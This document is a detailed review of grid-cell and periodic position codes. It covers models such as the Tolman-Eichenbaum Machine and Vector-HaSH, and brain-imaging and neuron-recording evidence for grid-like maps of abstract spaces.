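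Dorrell, Latham and colleagues explain why the solution consists of modules. A single cell can avoid negative activity most efficiently by combining a base frequency with its multiples, which gives it a regularly repeating pattern. But frequencies in simple ratios repeat together often, so many positions are hard to distinguish. The best compromise is to use simple ratios within each module and avoid them between modules. Their theory also predicts that the lattices of different modules are rotated by a few degrees relative to each other, and a rough comparison with recordings by Stensola and colleagues is consistent with this.

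When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells do better than grid cells in all four cases. This matters for artificial networks, which may well have more units than states. On a ring of states, a place code also meets the condition, with a matrix that passes activity from each unit to the next. The comparison covers only whether a movement rule exists, not how many examples a network would need to learn it. It gives a good reason for a brain with few neurons to use grids, but it doesn't directly test whether grids help a learner to generalise.

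### Objections and unexplained findings

*eLife* published the review with comments from three reviewers, who all thought it overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells support path integration. In what the review calls the most precise experiment, removing a type of glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatially selective cells intact. One reviewer replied that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the result has other possible interpretations. In their response, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated this evidence, but still thought that the experiments and models together point to path integration.

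The same reviewer noted that real cells in a module aren't exact shifted copies of each other. Their firing spots vary in strength, and their spacing and orientation differ slightly. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that a theory allowing small errors in path integration might explain the differences in orientation, but admit that the variation in strength has no obvious role so far. The reviewer also suggested that animals might have several modules for a reason unrelated to path integration.

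Distorted grids may be a more serious problem for a universal movement rule. The lattice bends in trapezoidal rooms, its spacing shrinks near walls, and firing spots shift in response to rewards. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2023), in *On local metrics, subjective spaces, and black holes*, cite such distortions as evidence against the view that grid cells provide a global measure of distance. If the distortions reflect the underlying code, the same step shifts the phases by different amounts in different places. Dorrell and Whittington prefer the explanation that the underlying grid is regular but cues such as walls reset its position, which makes the recorded pattern look bent. They concede that no existing model clearly connects the two accounts.

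The theory also predicts regular lattices in three dimensions, but recordings show irregularly scattered firing spots. Xu and colleagues cite more recent recordings from flying bats, which suggest the animals may reuse a two-dimensional grid aligned with their current plane of movement. If so, the grid system may be specialised for flat surfaces, which would make it a less obvious basis for abstract spaces with many dimensions.

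The mechanism is unsettled as well. Models that use a separate matrix for each move don't explain the direction-sensitive grid cells that the attractor circuit relies on. Some ordinary networks trained to path-integrate seem to do so with band cells, which fire in parallel stripes, and can still path-integrate without their grid cells.

### What an abstract space has to allow

For a periodic code to work in this way, moves through an abstract space must meet three conditions. Each move must be reversible, because a backward shift of the phases undoes a forward one. A move must have the same effect everywhere, because its matrix doesn't depend on the position. The order of moves must not matter, because shifts add up to the same total in any order.

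The last condition is specific to codes made of phases. If you turn a book a quarter of the way round one axis and then another, it can end up facing a different way than if you make the same turns in the opposite order. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues show that their equation also applies to positions on a sphere, where the order of rotations matters, but the resulting code uses more complicated functions than phases.

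**Number lines** meet all three conditions if the moves are additions. Adding 5 has the same effect at 2 as at 200, subtracting 5 undoes it, and adding 5 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 5. If doubling is also a move, the order matters, because doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. The code can also fail to match a scale at its ends. With periods 2 and 3, a step up from 5 leads back to the label of 0, but a lamp at its highest brightness stays there.

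Days of the week fit the conditions even better, because they repeat. "Three days later" means the same on any day, and "three days earlier" undoes it. But seven is prime, so the days can't be split into smaller modules with periods that multiply to seven. The natural code is a single module with seven units, which is the same as a place code. Multiple modules are more useful for the hours of the week, because periods 3, 7 and 8 label all 168 of them with 18 units. "The next working day" doesn't meet the conditions. It is one day after Monday but three days after Friday, and it can't be undone, because it leads to Monday from Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

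Family relations follow reliable rules but don't meet the conditions. In any family, a parent's brother is an uncle, but "parent" leads to more than one person, and "brother" may lead to several people or none. "Child" doesn't reliably undo "parent", because the child of a girl's mother may be the girl's sister. Order matters too, because a full brother's parent is one's own parent, not an uncle. If each relation were a fixed shift of phases, "parent" then "brother" would end at the same label as "brother" then "parent", so the code couldn't distinguish an uncle from a parent.

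A network can still reuse family relations without phases. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues point to 2001 work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who represented relations such as "father of" as matrices. Unlike phase shifts, matrices can give different results when multiplied in a different order, so the matrices for "parent" and "brother" could combine into one for "uncle" without making a brother's parent an uncle too. Such a network would also apply one rule per relation throughout the family, but those rules would not require its code to be periodic.

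## How content is attached to positions in the code

A network that updates its phases correctly can track its position, but it also needs a record of what is at each position. In the bird version of the lamp test, the moves work as they did for the lamp, so the network only has to learn which drawing is at each position, ideally after seeing each drawing once.

This requires the network to store the layout separately from its contents. A network could learn direct links, such as "the dog is north of the cat", but these become useless when the animals swap places. Learning them is also slow. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a layout with 42 links between neighbouring positions. An agent that understands the layout can infer all 42 links after an 18-step walk that visits every position, while an agent that memorises links has to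 travel each one.

The models in this section attach content to a reusable code by *binding*, which joins two representations into one. A network can use the joint representation and either original to recover the other. The models differ in how they bind and in how much of the code they learn.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) is named after Edward Tolman, who proposed that animals form cognitive maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus relates memories to one another. Whittington, Muller and colleagues presented a first version for two-dimensional layouts in *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (2018). The 2020 version added rankings and family trees.

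The model moves through a world of connected positions, each of which holds one of 45 objects. At every step it receives its last move and the object at its current position, but not its location, and it has to predict the next object. The worlds share one kind of layout but differ in size, and the objects are arranged at random in each, so neighbouring objects give no clue to the layout.

TEM has three groups of units. The *structural code* represents the position, the *sensory code* represents the object, and the *conjunctive code* binds the two. Each conjunctive unit pairs one structural unit with one sensory unit and is active only when both are. In the main simulations, there are 10 sensory units, and each object activates two of them. 40 of the 120 structural units feed into the memory, and pairing each of these with each sensory unit gives 400 conjunctive units.

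1. The move changes the structural code, through a set of weights specific to that move.
2. The new structural code serves as a cue to the memory, which settles on the stored conjunction that fits it best.
3. The network reads the predicted object from that conjunction.
4. The real object appears. The network binds it to the structural code and stores the new conjunction.

Suppose the model starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then goes west. It has never gone west from the pig, so it can't use a record of past moves to predict what it will find. But if the four moves return the structural code to its starting value, the model can use that value to retrieve the cat.

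The weights that update the structural code change slowly, by gradient descent over many worlds. The memory changes at every step by *Hebbian* learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Because the memory starts empty in each new world, only the slow weights can carry knowledge from one world to the next. They must produce a different code for each position, and the same code for a given position whichever route the model takes to it. Otherwise, the model would store an object under one code and look for it under another.

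Errors accumulate when the model updates the code from moves alone. To correct its estimate of its position, the model can use the object in view to retrieve earlier positions where that object appeared.

### What TEM infers, and why

On two-dimensional layouts, TEM typically learned the structure after 200 to 300 worlds, with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 steps in each. Early in training, it had to visit a position many times to remember the object there. Later, it predicted the object correctly on the second visit, even when it arrived by a new link. Its accuracy in a new world rose with the share of positions it had visited, rather than the share of links it had travelled. In the 2018 version, Whittington and colleagues had found that accuracy on untravelled links was well above the 2% expected from guessing.

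The non-spatial tests worked the same way. After seeing that A ranks above B, B above C, and so on down to E, the model answered "B" when asked what is three places above E. After learning that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it named Fran as Bob's niece. The family trees had 15 or 31 people and ignored gender. Every parent had two children, and "child 1" and "child 2" were separate relations, so each relation led to at most one person.

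TEM therefore passes the test on new content, though only the arrangement is new, since the 45 objects stay the same. The link from the pig to the cat also combines a familiar object with a familiar move in a new way, but the model has already seen the cat at that position. It never has to infer what is at a position it hasn't visited. The worlds came from a fixed range of sizes (64 to 121 positions for square layouts) and the training walks were already long, so these results don't cover shifted regions or longer inputs.

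On two-dimensional layouts, many structural units developed repeating patterns like those of grid cells and band cells. The family-tree results suggest that the inference doesn't require these patterns, since TEM's learned weights can distinguish an uncle from a parent, which fixed phase shifts can't do. Separating structure from content and learning a movement rule are enough to explain the result.

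Whittington and colleagues also built part of the modular structure into their model. The model learned its periods, but they supplied the separate groups and a push towards different scales. They divided the structural units into five parallel streams that have separate movement weights and interact only through the memory. During recall, streams meant for large scales influence those meant for small scales, but not the reverse. The researchers report that this asymmetry speeds up learning without affecting accuracy.

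The model also predicts where place cells will tend to fire when an animal enters a different room. These new positions had seemed random. If place cells bind structure to content as TEM's conjunctive units do, a place cell should tend to move to positions where the same grid cells are active as before. Whittington and colleagues tested this in recordings from two earlier experiments. They measured each grid cell's activity at the position where each place cell was most active, and compared the values between two environments. The correlation was 0.32 across 115 pairs of cells in rats and 0.27 across 64 pairs in mice, close to the 0.31 in the model. This modestly supports the proposed wiring in physical space, but it doesn't test whether the animals use it to generalise.

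### TEM as a transformer

A transformer combines information from different parts of its input by *attention*. It compares a *query* from the current item with a *key* from each earlier one, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and averages the items' *values* using those weights. A positional encoding is a signal added to each item that marks its position in the input.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that recall in TEM is nearly the same calculation. When a cue enters TEM's memory, each stored conjunction contributes in proportion to its similarity to the cue. Since every conjunction is a product of structure and content, and the cue contains only structure, this similarity depends on how well the two structural codes match. If recall takes a single pass and all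 memories have equal strength, the result is

retrieved content = Σ (g_now · g_past) x_past,

where g is the structural code, x is the content, and the sum runs over past steps. A transformer does the same, except that it first converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1.

The transformer version of TEM takes its queries and keys only from the positional encodings, and its values only from the objects. In an ordinary transformer the encodings count steps, but this model uses learned weights to compute each encoding from the previous one and the latest move. Two visits to the same place can therefore have the same encoding even if they are hundreds of steps apart.

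This version also developed grid-like and band-like patterns, and it learned to predict objects across untravelled links with much less training. Whittington and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 weight updates, whereas the original needed up to 50,000. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because they hadn't optimised the original implementation for speed. Like TEM, the transformer version passes the test on new content, and it strictly separates structure from content, because no information about objects enters the addresses.

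Adding a third kind of information to TEM's conjunctions would multiply the number of conjunctive units, while the transformer version would need new units only for that information. But it needs a separate memory unit for every stored item.

### Vector-HaSH: memories hung on a fixed grid code

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents Vector-HaSH, a model that starts with a complete grid code and uses it as a scaffold for memories of any kind, whereas TEM has to learn its structural code.

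| | TEM | Vector-HaSH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position code | learned slowly over many worlds | fixed grid states in several modules |
| Movement rule | learned slowly, with separate weights for each move | built in as a shift of phases |
| Connections from the position code to the hippocampus | fixed | random and fixed |
| Connections from the hippocampus back to the position code | no fixed scaffold | learned once, then fixed |
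| Record of what is where | stored at every step, emptied in each new world | stored after one exposure, kept across rooms |

The grid cells and hippocampal units form a loop. A grid state activates a pattern of hippocampal units, and the return connections reproduce the same grid state. If noise disturbs the hippocampal pattern, the loop restores it. Chandra and colleagues proved that every grid state becomes stable once there are enough hippocampal units, and that the number required grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They estimate that ten modules with 100 states each would give about 10²⁰ stable states with only about 1,000 grid and hippocampal cells.

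The return connections also don't need training on every state. With periods 3, 4 and 5 in two dimensions, the code has 3,600 states and the largest module has 25. Training on a run of on the order of 75 neighbouring states is enough to stabilise all 3,600. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the grid states with random patterns with equally few active cells, this generalisation almost disappeared.

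This form of generalisation to a shifted region comes from the regular structure of the grid code. It keeps the addresses stable but does not determine what the network should answer there.

### How memories fade in Vector-HaSH

The model stores a memory by linking the hippocampal pattern of an unused grid state to the incoming sensory pattern. A damaged version of the sensory pattern can later activate roughly the right hippocampal pattern. The loop then restores the exact hippocampal pattern, and the outgoing connections reconstruct the original input.

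In a standard Hopfield network, the stored patterns themselves determine the stable states. The network recalls patterns well up to a limit roughly proportional to its number of neurons, but adding more patterns beyond that destroys even the old memories. Vector-HaSH recalls perfectly until the number of patterns equals the number of hippocampal units. After that, the detail it recovers per pattern falls in inverse proportion to the number stored. The model still usually finds the right address, and what it reconstructs is closer to the original than to any other stored pattern. It also recalled natural images better than a network of the same size and shape whose weights were all trained by gradient descent.

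The model has an enormous number of addresses, but its plastic connections limit the total amount of detail it can store. Extra addresses only let it spread that detail over more items.

Vector-HaSH stores each transition in a sequence as a two-dimensional shift that moves the grid code to its next state, so it has to recall only the shift. A conventional network has to reconstruct each whole pattern from the one before, and in tests by Chandra and colleagues such networks failed within about 50 steps. With grid periods of 5, 9 and 13 and 500 hippocampal units, Vector-HaSH reproduced a path of 14,000 steps, although the content attached to each step becomes less detailed as the sequence grows. This works because the same movement rule applies to every grid state. However, the model is recalling a sequence it has experienced in full, not extending a rule to longer inputs.

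Vector-HaSH also passes a version of the new-content test. After sparse exploration of a new room, it predicted the landmarks along a new route, even though it had stored 596 other associations. Like TEM, it can only predict landmarks it has encountered before. Its contents can be replaced because they are stored separately, and the grid code gives a location the same address whichever route leads there. The designers built in the code and its movement rule, so the result is evidence that the code can transfer to new rooms, but not that a network can learn it.

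### Binding by multiplication

TEM and Vector-HaSH bind content to positions by changing connections. In *Binding in hippocampal-entorhinal circuits enables compositionality in cognitive maps*, Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues (2024) use an operation that needs no new connections. They represent each residue, or phase, as a long list of complex numbers, and bind two lists by multiplying them entry by entry. If every number has length 1, each is determined by its angle, and multiplying two of them adds their angles.

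This small example uses periods 3 and 4 and lists of four angles, though a real model would use hundreds or thousands of angles. For period 3, let phase 1 have the angles 120°, 240°, 240° and 120°. Doubling them gives phase 2, and tripling them gives phase 0, because each angle becomes a whole number of turns. For period 4, let phase 1 have the angles 90°, 270°, 90° and 180°, which all return to 0° when multiplied by four. State 11 has phase 2 for period 3 and phase 3 for period 4, and binding works as follows.

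| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 2 of period 3 | 240° | 120° | 120° | 240° |
| Phase 3 of period 4 | 270° | 90° | 270° | 180° |
| State 11 (sum of the rows above) | 150° | 210° | 30° | 60° |
| Wren (random angles) | 80° | 310° | 200° | 20° |
| Wren at state 11 | 230° | 160° | 230° | 80° |

Subtracting the angles of state 11 from the last row recovers the wren, and subtracting the wren's angles recovers state 11. Moving one step forward also works by adding angles, in this case those of the two phase-1 lists, which together have the angles 210°, 150°, 330° and 300°. Adding these to state 11 gives 0° in every entry, which is the label of state 0, because the code repeats after 12 states.

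Because multiplication is nonlinear, a linear readout can pick out any single state from the bound label if the label has enough entries. It can't do this from a list of phases. Kymn and colleagues compare the bound label to the activity of place cells, and the separate phase vectors to grid modules.

A network that receives only a noisy version of the bound vector has to find both phases at once. It starts with a rough estimate for each module. If its estimate for period 4 is phase 3, it subtracts that phase's angles from the input, leaving roughly 240°, 120°, 120° and 240°. Of the three vectors stored for period 3, the one for phase 2 is closest to this result, so the module moves towards phase 2. The network then uses this improved estimate to refine the one for period 4, and repeats the process until the modules' estimates are consistent. This modular attractor network also limits the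 build-up of errors during path integration. The number of positions it can reliably recover grows faster than linearly with vector length.

In this model, the periodic code provides the range of positions, and multiplication attaches content to them. The experiments on path integration, resistance to noise and recall of sequences in a conceptual space test how well the representation works, but none of them trains a network on some cases and tests it on one of the four kinds of new case. The algebra guarantees that any content can be attached to any position, but a network still has to learn how to use the result.

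### A grid-cell vector algebra and its family trees

*A Grid Cell-Inspired Structured Vector Algebra for Cognitive Maps* (Krausse, Neftci and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of binding closer to the brain's grid code. Single units in its model have hexagonal patterns, whereas those in earlier models of this type usually respond in stripes. Each module is a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 units. The model has five scales, each 1.42 times the last, and 23 orientations, which makes 3,105 units. Binding shifts the activity pattern in each module by the phases of the other vector.

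The algebra represents several things at once by adding their vectors. A scene with a green apple and a yellow banana becomes

(green ⊙ apple) + (yellow ⊙ banana),

where ⊙ stands for binding. Unbinding "green" turns the first part into "apple" and the second into a vector that resembles nothing in the model's vocabulary. The network compares the sum with every known item and picks the closest, the apple. Each extra item adds noise, so a vector of fixed size can hold only so many.

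In one experiment, Krausse and colleagues bound five objects to their positions and times and added the results into a single vector. A clean-up network like the one described above recovered an object's features in fewer than 25 rounds. In another experiment, without noise, the model tracked a moving position for 100 steps with a mean squared error of 0.17 pixels.

The family-tree test used two trees of the same shape with five people each. Alice is at the top of the first, with Bob on the left branch and Charles on the right. Fred, George and Harry hold the same places in the second. The question is who corresponds to Charles in the second family. The model unbinds the first tree from the second, which produces a sum of many terms. One of them comes from Harry and Charles, who are both bound to the vector R for "right branch":

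(Harry ⊙ R) ⊙⁻¹ (Charles ⊙ R) = Harry ⊙⁻¹ Charles.

Here ⊙⁻¹ stands for unbinding. The two copies of R cancel, and binding the whole sum to "Charles" gives "Harry" plus noise. The model then picks the right name from this noisy result.

This test needs an extra operation to represent order, because binding alone gives "left, then right" the same label as "right, then left". Phase shifts have the same problem with the uncle relation. To distinguish the two orders, Krausse and colleagues rearrange the modules' activity once for each additional level of the tree.

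The model handles new content in that any names could fill the trees, but this follows from the algebra, since the names and branches are random vectors and nothing is learned. The branches aren't positions in a grid code, and any distinct vectors would cancel in the same way. The analogy rests on binding, with no clear role for periodicity. The task is also narrower than TEM's, because the model matches people in corresponding places but doesn't work out new relations within a family.

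### Building new environments from familiar parts

All the models so far attach different contents to one map. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) builds the map itself from reusable parts. It starts from cells that represent the distance and direction to a wall, an object or a reward. The animal's movements can update these vector codes, just as they update grid cells. If a reward lies to the east and the animal goes north, the reward is now to the south-east.

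The model binds such codes to a grid-like code for location and stores the result in the hippocampus. When the animal returns to a place, the location code retrieves the directions to the walls and the reward, which indicate where to go. A new room is a new combination of these parts, so the animal shouldn't have to learn how to behave there.

To test this, Bakermans and colleagues trained networks to choose the best move from a description of the current state. One network received only the current location in the room. The other received the vectors from that location to the walls and the reward. Both did well in the room they had trained in. When the walls and the reward were in new places, the first network failed, while the second still chose moves that led to the reward, even when the route went around several walls.

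Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to compositional generalisation in the strict sense, because the network acts correctly in new arrangements of familiar elements. But the test is less demanding than the one on the lamp grid, because Bakermans and colleagues placed the walls and rewards at random and did not withhold a particular set of combinations from training. They also gave the network the correct vectors, so it didn't have to discover the parts. The successful network chose its moves using a description that left out the location code, so the result depends on the separate vectors to walls and rewards, not on a periodic code.

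A full agent would have to work out the vectors itself. In further simulations, an agent kept track of the vector to each wall or reward as it explored. If it had learned about a wall before finding the reward, it could choose the right move on its first visit to places behind the wall. An agent that began recording the structure only after finding the reward had to rediscover the wall.

Visiting every location to update it is slow, so Bakermans and colleagues propose that the hippocampus also updates locations during *replay*, when cells reactivate sequences of places while the animal is elsewhere. Their analysis of rodent recordings fits this proposal. After replay that involved a newly discovered landmark, cells began to fire at the replayed places. When the landmark moved, new firing spots appeared at the same distance and direction from it as before.

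## Evidence for grid-like codes of abstract spaces in brains

Much of the interest in grid-like codes for abstract spaces comes from experiments suggesting that brains use them. Researchers can record from single neurons in rats and monkeys but rarely in people, so most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Its smallest unit of measurement, the voxel, averages over thousands of neurons.

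### The sixfold signal

On a triangular lattice, the lines joining neighbouring firing spots run in six directions, 60° apart. In 2010, Doeller and colleagues used this symmetry to devise a test for grid cells in people. fMRI activity in the entorhinal cortex should rise and fall six times as a person's direction of travel through a virtual landscape turns through a full circle.

Researchers usually begin by fitting part of the data with

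activity = a·cos(6θ) + b·sin(6θ),

plus terms for other influences, where θ is the direction of travel. The values of a and b give the presumed orientation of the lattice, φ. In the rest of the data, the researchers then check whether activity differs between directions that line up with the lattice and those halfway between. If φ is 10°, the aligned directions are 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and the misaligned ones are 40°, 100°, 160° and so on. As a control, many studies also look for patterns that repeat four, five, seven or eight times per turn, which a triangular lattice shouldn't produce.

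The test works in any two-dimensional space. With the lamp, turning up the brightness alone is a move at 0°, and making the light one step brighter and one step warmer is a move at 45°.

It isn't obvious why a voxel should show such a signal. If its grid cells' firing didn't depend on the direction of travel and their phases were evenly spread, their total activity would be much the same in every direction. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three possible explanations.

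- Some grid cells also respond to the direction the animal is facing. If their preferred directions line up with the lattice, total activity is higher along its axes.
- Moving along an axis activates fewer cells, but activates each of them more often. If cells respond less after repeated activity, total activity is lower along the axes.
- Neighbouring cells may have similar phases, in which case the voxel as a whole has a lattice-like pattern.

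All three explanations could produce a sixfold signal under ideal conditions, but its strength varied by orders of magnitude. The first did best, although it requires cells with narrow directional tuning that closely matches the lattice. The available recordings were too limited to show whether the second is right, and the third had no clear support. The signal also depended considerably on the simulated path, partly because a winding path can itself favour some directions over others.

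Even a clear sixfold signal shows only the orientation of a lattice. It doesn't show the period or whether there are several modules with different periods, so it can't confirm the combination of phases that gives a grid-like code its capacity. A test for sixfold symmetry can also miss codes that are grid-like in the broader sense. For example, if each dial of the lamp had its own periodic modules, the code need not repeat every 60°.

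### Birds, smells and other two-dimensional spaces

In 2016, Constantinescu and colleagues applied the test to drawings of birds that varied in neck and leg length. Participants first learned which shapes went with which Christmas symbols. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (2020) recounts that, in the scanner, participants watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for another four, and then chose the symbol that went with the shape it would have reached. The sixfold signal appeared in a set of brain regions very similar to those that show it during spatial navigation. It was consistent between sessions, whether they were within an hour of each other or more than a week apart.

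Bao and colleagues (2019) looked for a grid-like code for smells. *The hearing hippocampus*, a 2022 review, describes the space of smells they used as an imagined two-dimensional space. The *grid cells* page of Neuroscience News reports grid-like activity in the entorhinal cortex and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

Later studies extended the approach to other spaces. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (2024) reports a grid-like entorhinal signal as participants followed values that changed over time. Every block included paths in directions from 0° to 350° in 10° steps, so uneven sampling of directions is unlikely to explain the signal. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) reports that entorhinal activity patterns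 were similar for movements through two different sets of imaginary molecules when the directions of those movements differed by a multiple of 60°.

Not every space gave this result. As its title indicates, the 2020 vowel study found patterns that weren't hexagonal.

*Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* (2026) links the sixfold entorhinal signal to performance. Participants altered objects to match a central prototype. Their hippocampal activity and their performance both rose and fell three times over a full circle of movement directions, in step with the entorhinal signal. This suggests that the signal is related to navigating a space, but the study didn't test transfer to a new one.

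### Other causes, analytic choices and replications

Eye movements could produce a sixfold signal that looks like a map of concepts. *Hexadirectional coding of visual space* (2018) reports that the entorhinal cortex shows a sixfold signal for gaze direction alone. If participants look upwards when they imagine a bird's neck growing, some of the apparent "bird space" could be visual space, which grid cells could represent without an abstract code. The 2018 study itself draws a conclusion more favourable to abstract codes, that the grid system has a more general role than mapping the local environment.

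Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they analyse the data. In 2017, *The GridCAT* introduced a software toolbox partly because the field had no standard analysis tools. One important choice is which brain region to use for estimating the lattice's orientation. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) estimated it from several regions, and only two of these estimates gave consistent signals elsewhere in the brain. The study corrected for testing many locations, but that kind of correction doesn't automatically cover the choice between several orientations. Estimating the orientation and testing it on separate data prevents circular reasoning but can't remove this freedom.

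The signal has been hard to detect even in physical space, where the case for it should be strongest. Kransberg, Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, couldn't reproduce the earlier findings in 64 adults who moved passively through a virtual room and remembered where objects were. Their participants were aged 18 to 78, and the entorhinal cortex is vulnerable to ageing, so the signal may have been harder to detect than in a group of young adults. *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* (2023) reports the signal in participants who watched someone else navigate, but no significant signal when the participants retraced the paths themselves, despite several analyses.

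On the other side, Bin Khalid and colleagues cite five studies from 2015 to 2020 that replicated the signal, including the bird study. Recordings from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy have also shown grid-like firing in virtual environments, but *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus* (2022) reports that the patterns are noisier and rarer than in rodents. A sixfold signal probably occurs in some tasks, but a single positive result is weak evidence, especially if the brain region or the analysis wasn't fixed in advance.

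### Single neurons in rats and monkeys

Recording neurons directly avoids having to infer the activity of cells from voxels. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, trained rats to hold down a joystick while a tone rose in pitch and to release it when the pitch was within a target range. The pitch rose at different speeds in different trials, so the rats couldn't rely on timing alone. About 40% of 2,208 hippocampal cells and 51% of 1,164 entorhinal cells changed their firing as the task progressed, and some fired around particular pitches. When the rats heard the tones without doing the task, almost none of the hippocampal cells responded.

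Aronov and colleagues identified 105 grid cells while the rats searched for food in an enclosure, and 34% of these also changed their firing during the tone task. Cells from modules with larger spacing tended to fire for longer stretches of the task. But most grid cells fired at no more than three points in the task, too few for the researchers to test for a lattice.

The experiment therefore shows that grid cells can contribute to a non-spatial task, but not that they represent pitch periodically. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* (2021), a critical review, points out that only 9.4% of the entorhinal cells and 5.5% of the hippocampal ones responded to particular pitches. Many of the others responded to events such as pressing or releasing the joystick. Pitch may also not be purely abstract. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* (2026) notes that high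 pitches are naturally associated with high places, which might explain why spatial cells respond to pitch.

*Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex* (Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri, 2024) reports more direct evidence of periodic firing. Two macaques learned the order of six pictures spaced evenly along a line. On each trial, they saw a starting picture and a target picture, then had to push a joystick in the right direction for the right length of time without seeing the pictures in between. Neighbouring pictures were 0.65 seconds apart, so moving three pictures along took 1.95 seconds.

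There were 30 possible journeys, counting each direction separately. The monkeys trained on 15 and performed well on the other 15 from the first session. This resembles the test on the lamp grid, because the pictures were familiar but their combinations were new. But the monkeys had already moved along the line with all the pictures visible, so they knew the layout before they had to imagine it.

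In the entorhinal cortex, 37% of the recorded neurons in one monkey and 36% in the other fired periodically, with peaks about 0.65 seconds apart. The monkeys' eyes and hands did not move with this rhythm. Periodicity was weaker on trials that the monkeys got wrong, and the rhythm was slightly slower when they overshot the target. These results link the periodic firing to tracking position, but they don't show that it caused the monkeys' success on the new journeys.

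The neurons also differed from a grid-like code with several modules. A pattern that repeats at every picture has the same phase at each one, so it can mark steps but can't identify the picture. Other entorhinal neurons carried some of the missing information, because their firing rose or fell to a level that depended on the distance travelled. The monkeys may have combined one periodic signal with a gradually changing one. The pictures had appeared on a visible line, so the experiment tested imagined movement more than the coding of a fully abstract space.

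### Shared codes for different contents

A brain that reuses a map for new content should show similar activity in spaces that have the same layout but contain different things. *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* (Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four networks of associated pictures. Two networks were triangular lattices, one with 36 pictures and one with 42, and the other two consisted of clusters. The 28 participants saw only neighbouring pictures together and never the layout, but after training they could judge which of two distant pictures was closer to a third.

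The lattices differed in size, so no position in one had an exact counterpart in the other. Mark and colleagues therefore compared how voxels varied together. When an animal enters a new room, the firing spots of a grid module shift and rotate as a group, so cells that were active together remain so. The researchers identified the main patterns of shared variation among voxels in the data from one network, then measured how much of the variation in the data from another network these patterns explained.

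In the right entorhinal cortex, activity patterns from the lattices explained activity during lattice blocks better than patterns from the clusters did. The result also held in a region the team had identified in an earlier study. This is good evidence that the entorhinal cortex represents something about a lattice beyond its pictures or size, but not that the representation is periodic. The comparison also included each lattice with itself in a different scanning run, so it measures more than what carried over from one lattice to the other.

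The equivalent test for clustered networks found no shared patterns. Activity wasn't consistent even between runs of the same clustered network, so this result can't show whether the entorhinal cortex specialises in lattices. The participants had also learned all four networks before the scan, so the experiment couldn't test whether the shared patterns help people learn a new one.

Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, taught 23 participants two networks, red and blue, which had the same shape but arranged the same 17 objects differently. Suppose the bed in the red network has the same position as the lamp in the blue one. If a brain region represents positions separately from objects, seeing the bed in the red network should affect the region's response to an object near the lamp in the blue network. The study could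 measure this effect because brain responses tend to be weaker when successive items have similar representations.

The medial prefrontal cortex represented the shared layout, but only in the second scan, one to six days after the first. A second kind of analysis gave the same result. The effect overlapped with the area where Constantinescu and colleagues had found a sixfold signal, but the entorhinal cortex showed no such change. Baram and colleagues call any connection with grid cells "purely speculative". They also suggest adding a third network with the same layout to test whether the representation helps people learn the new network.

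*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) tested for the sixfold signal itself. It treated a change of emotion as a move through a two-dimensional space, defined by how pleasant and how activating the emotion is. In the scanner, 18 participants watched faces change expression and read pairs of phrases that conveyed different emotions.

In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity patterns had an average correlation of 0.0801 for two aligned moves and 0.0729 for an aligned move and a misaligned one. The difference of 0.0072 is small but fairly consistent across participants. Ma and Kragel found no such effect for rotational symmetries other than sixfold. The sixfold effect remained when they matched the pairs for the emotions involved, the person or setting shown and the participant's answer. They found no effect in the entorhinal cortex, where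 the imaging signal was weaker.

To see whether faces and phrases shared the code, they estimated the lattice's orientation from one and tested it on the other. They used two versions of the emotional space, one based on direct ratings of its two dimensions and one derived from ratings of emotions such as fear and sadness. The table gives the difference in correlation between aligned and misaligned pairs.

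| Basis of the space | From phrases to faces | From faces to phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of pleasantness and activation | 0.0117 | 0.0072 |
| Ratings of separate emotions | 0.0123 | 0.0002 |

Three of the four tests were statistically significant, and the last showed essentially no effect. The orientation may therefore be shared between faces and phrases, but this is uncertain because there were so few participants, the effects were so small, and the results were inconsistent across tests.

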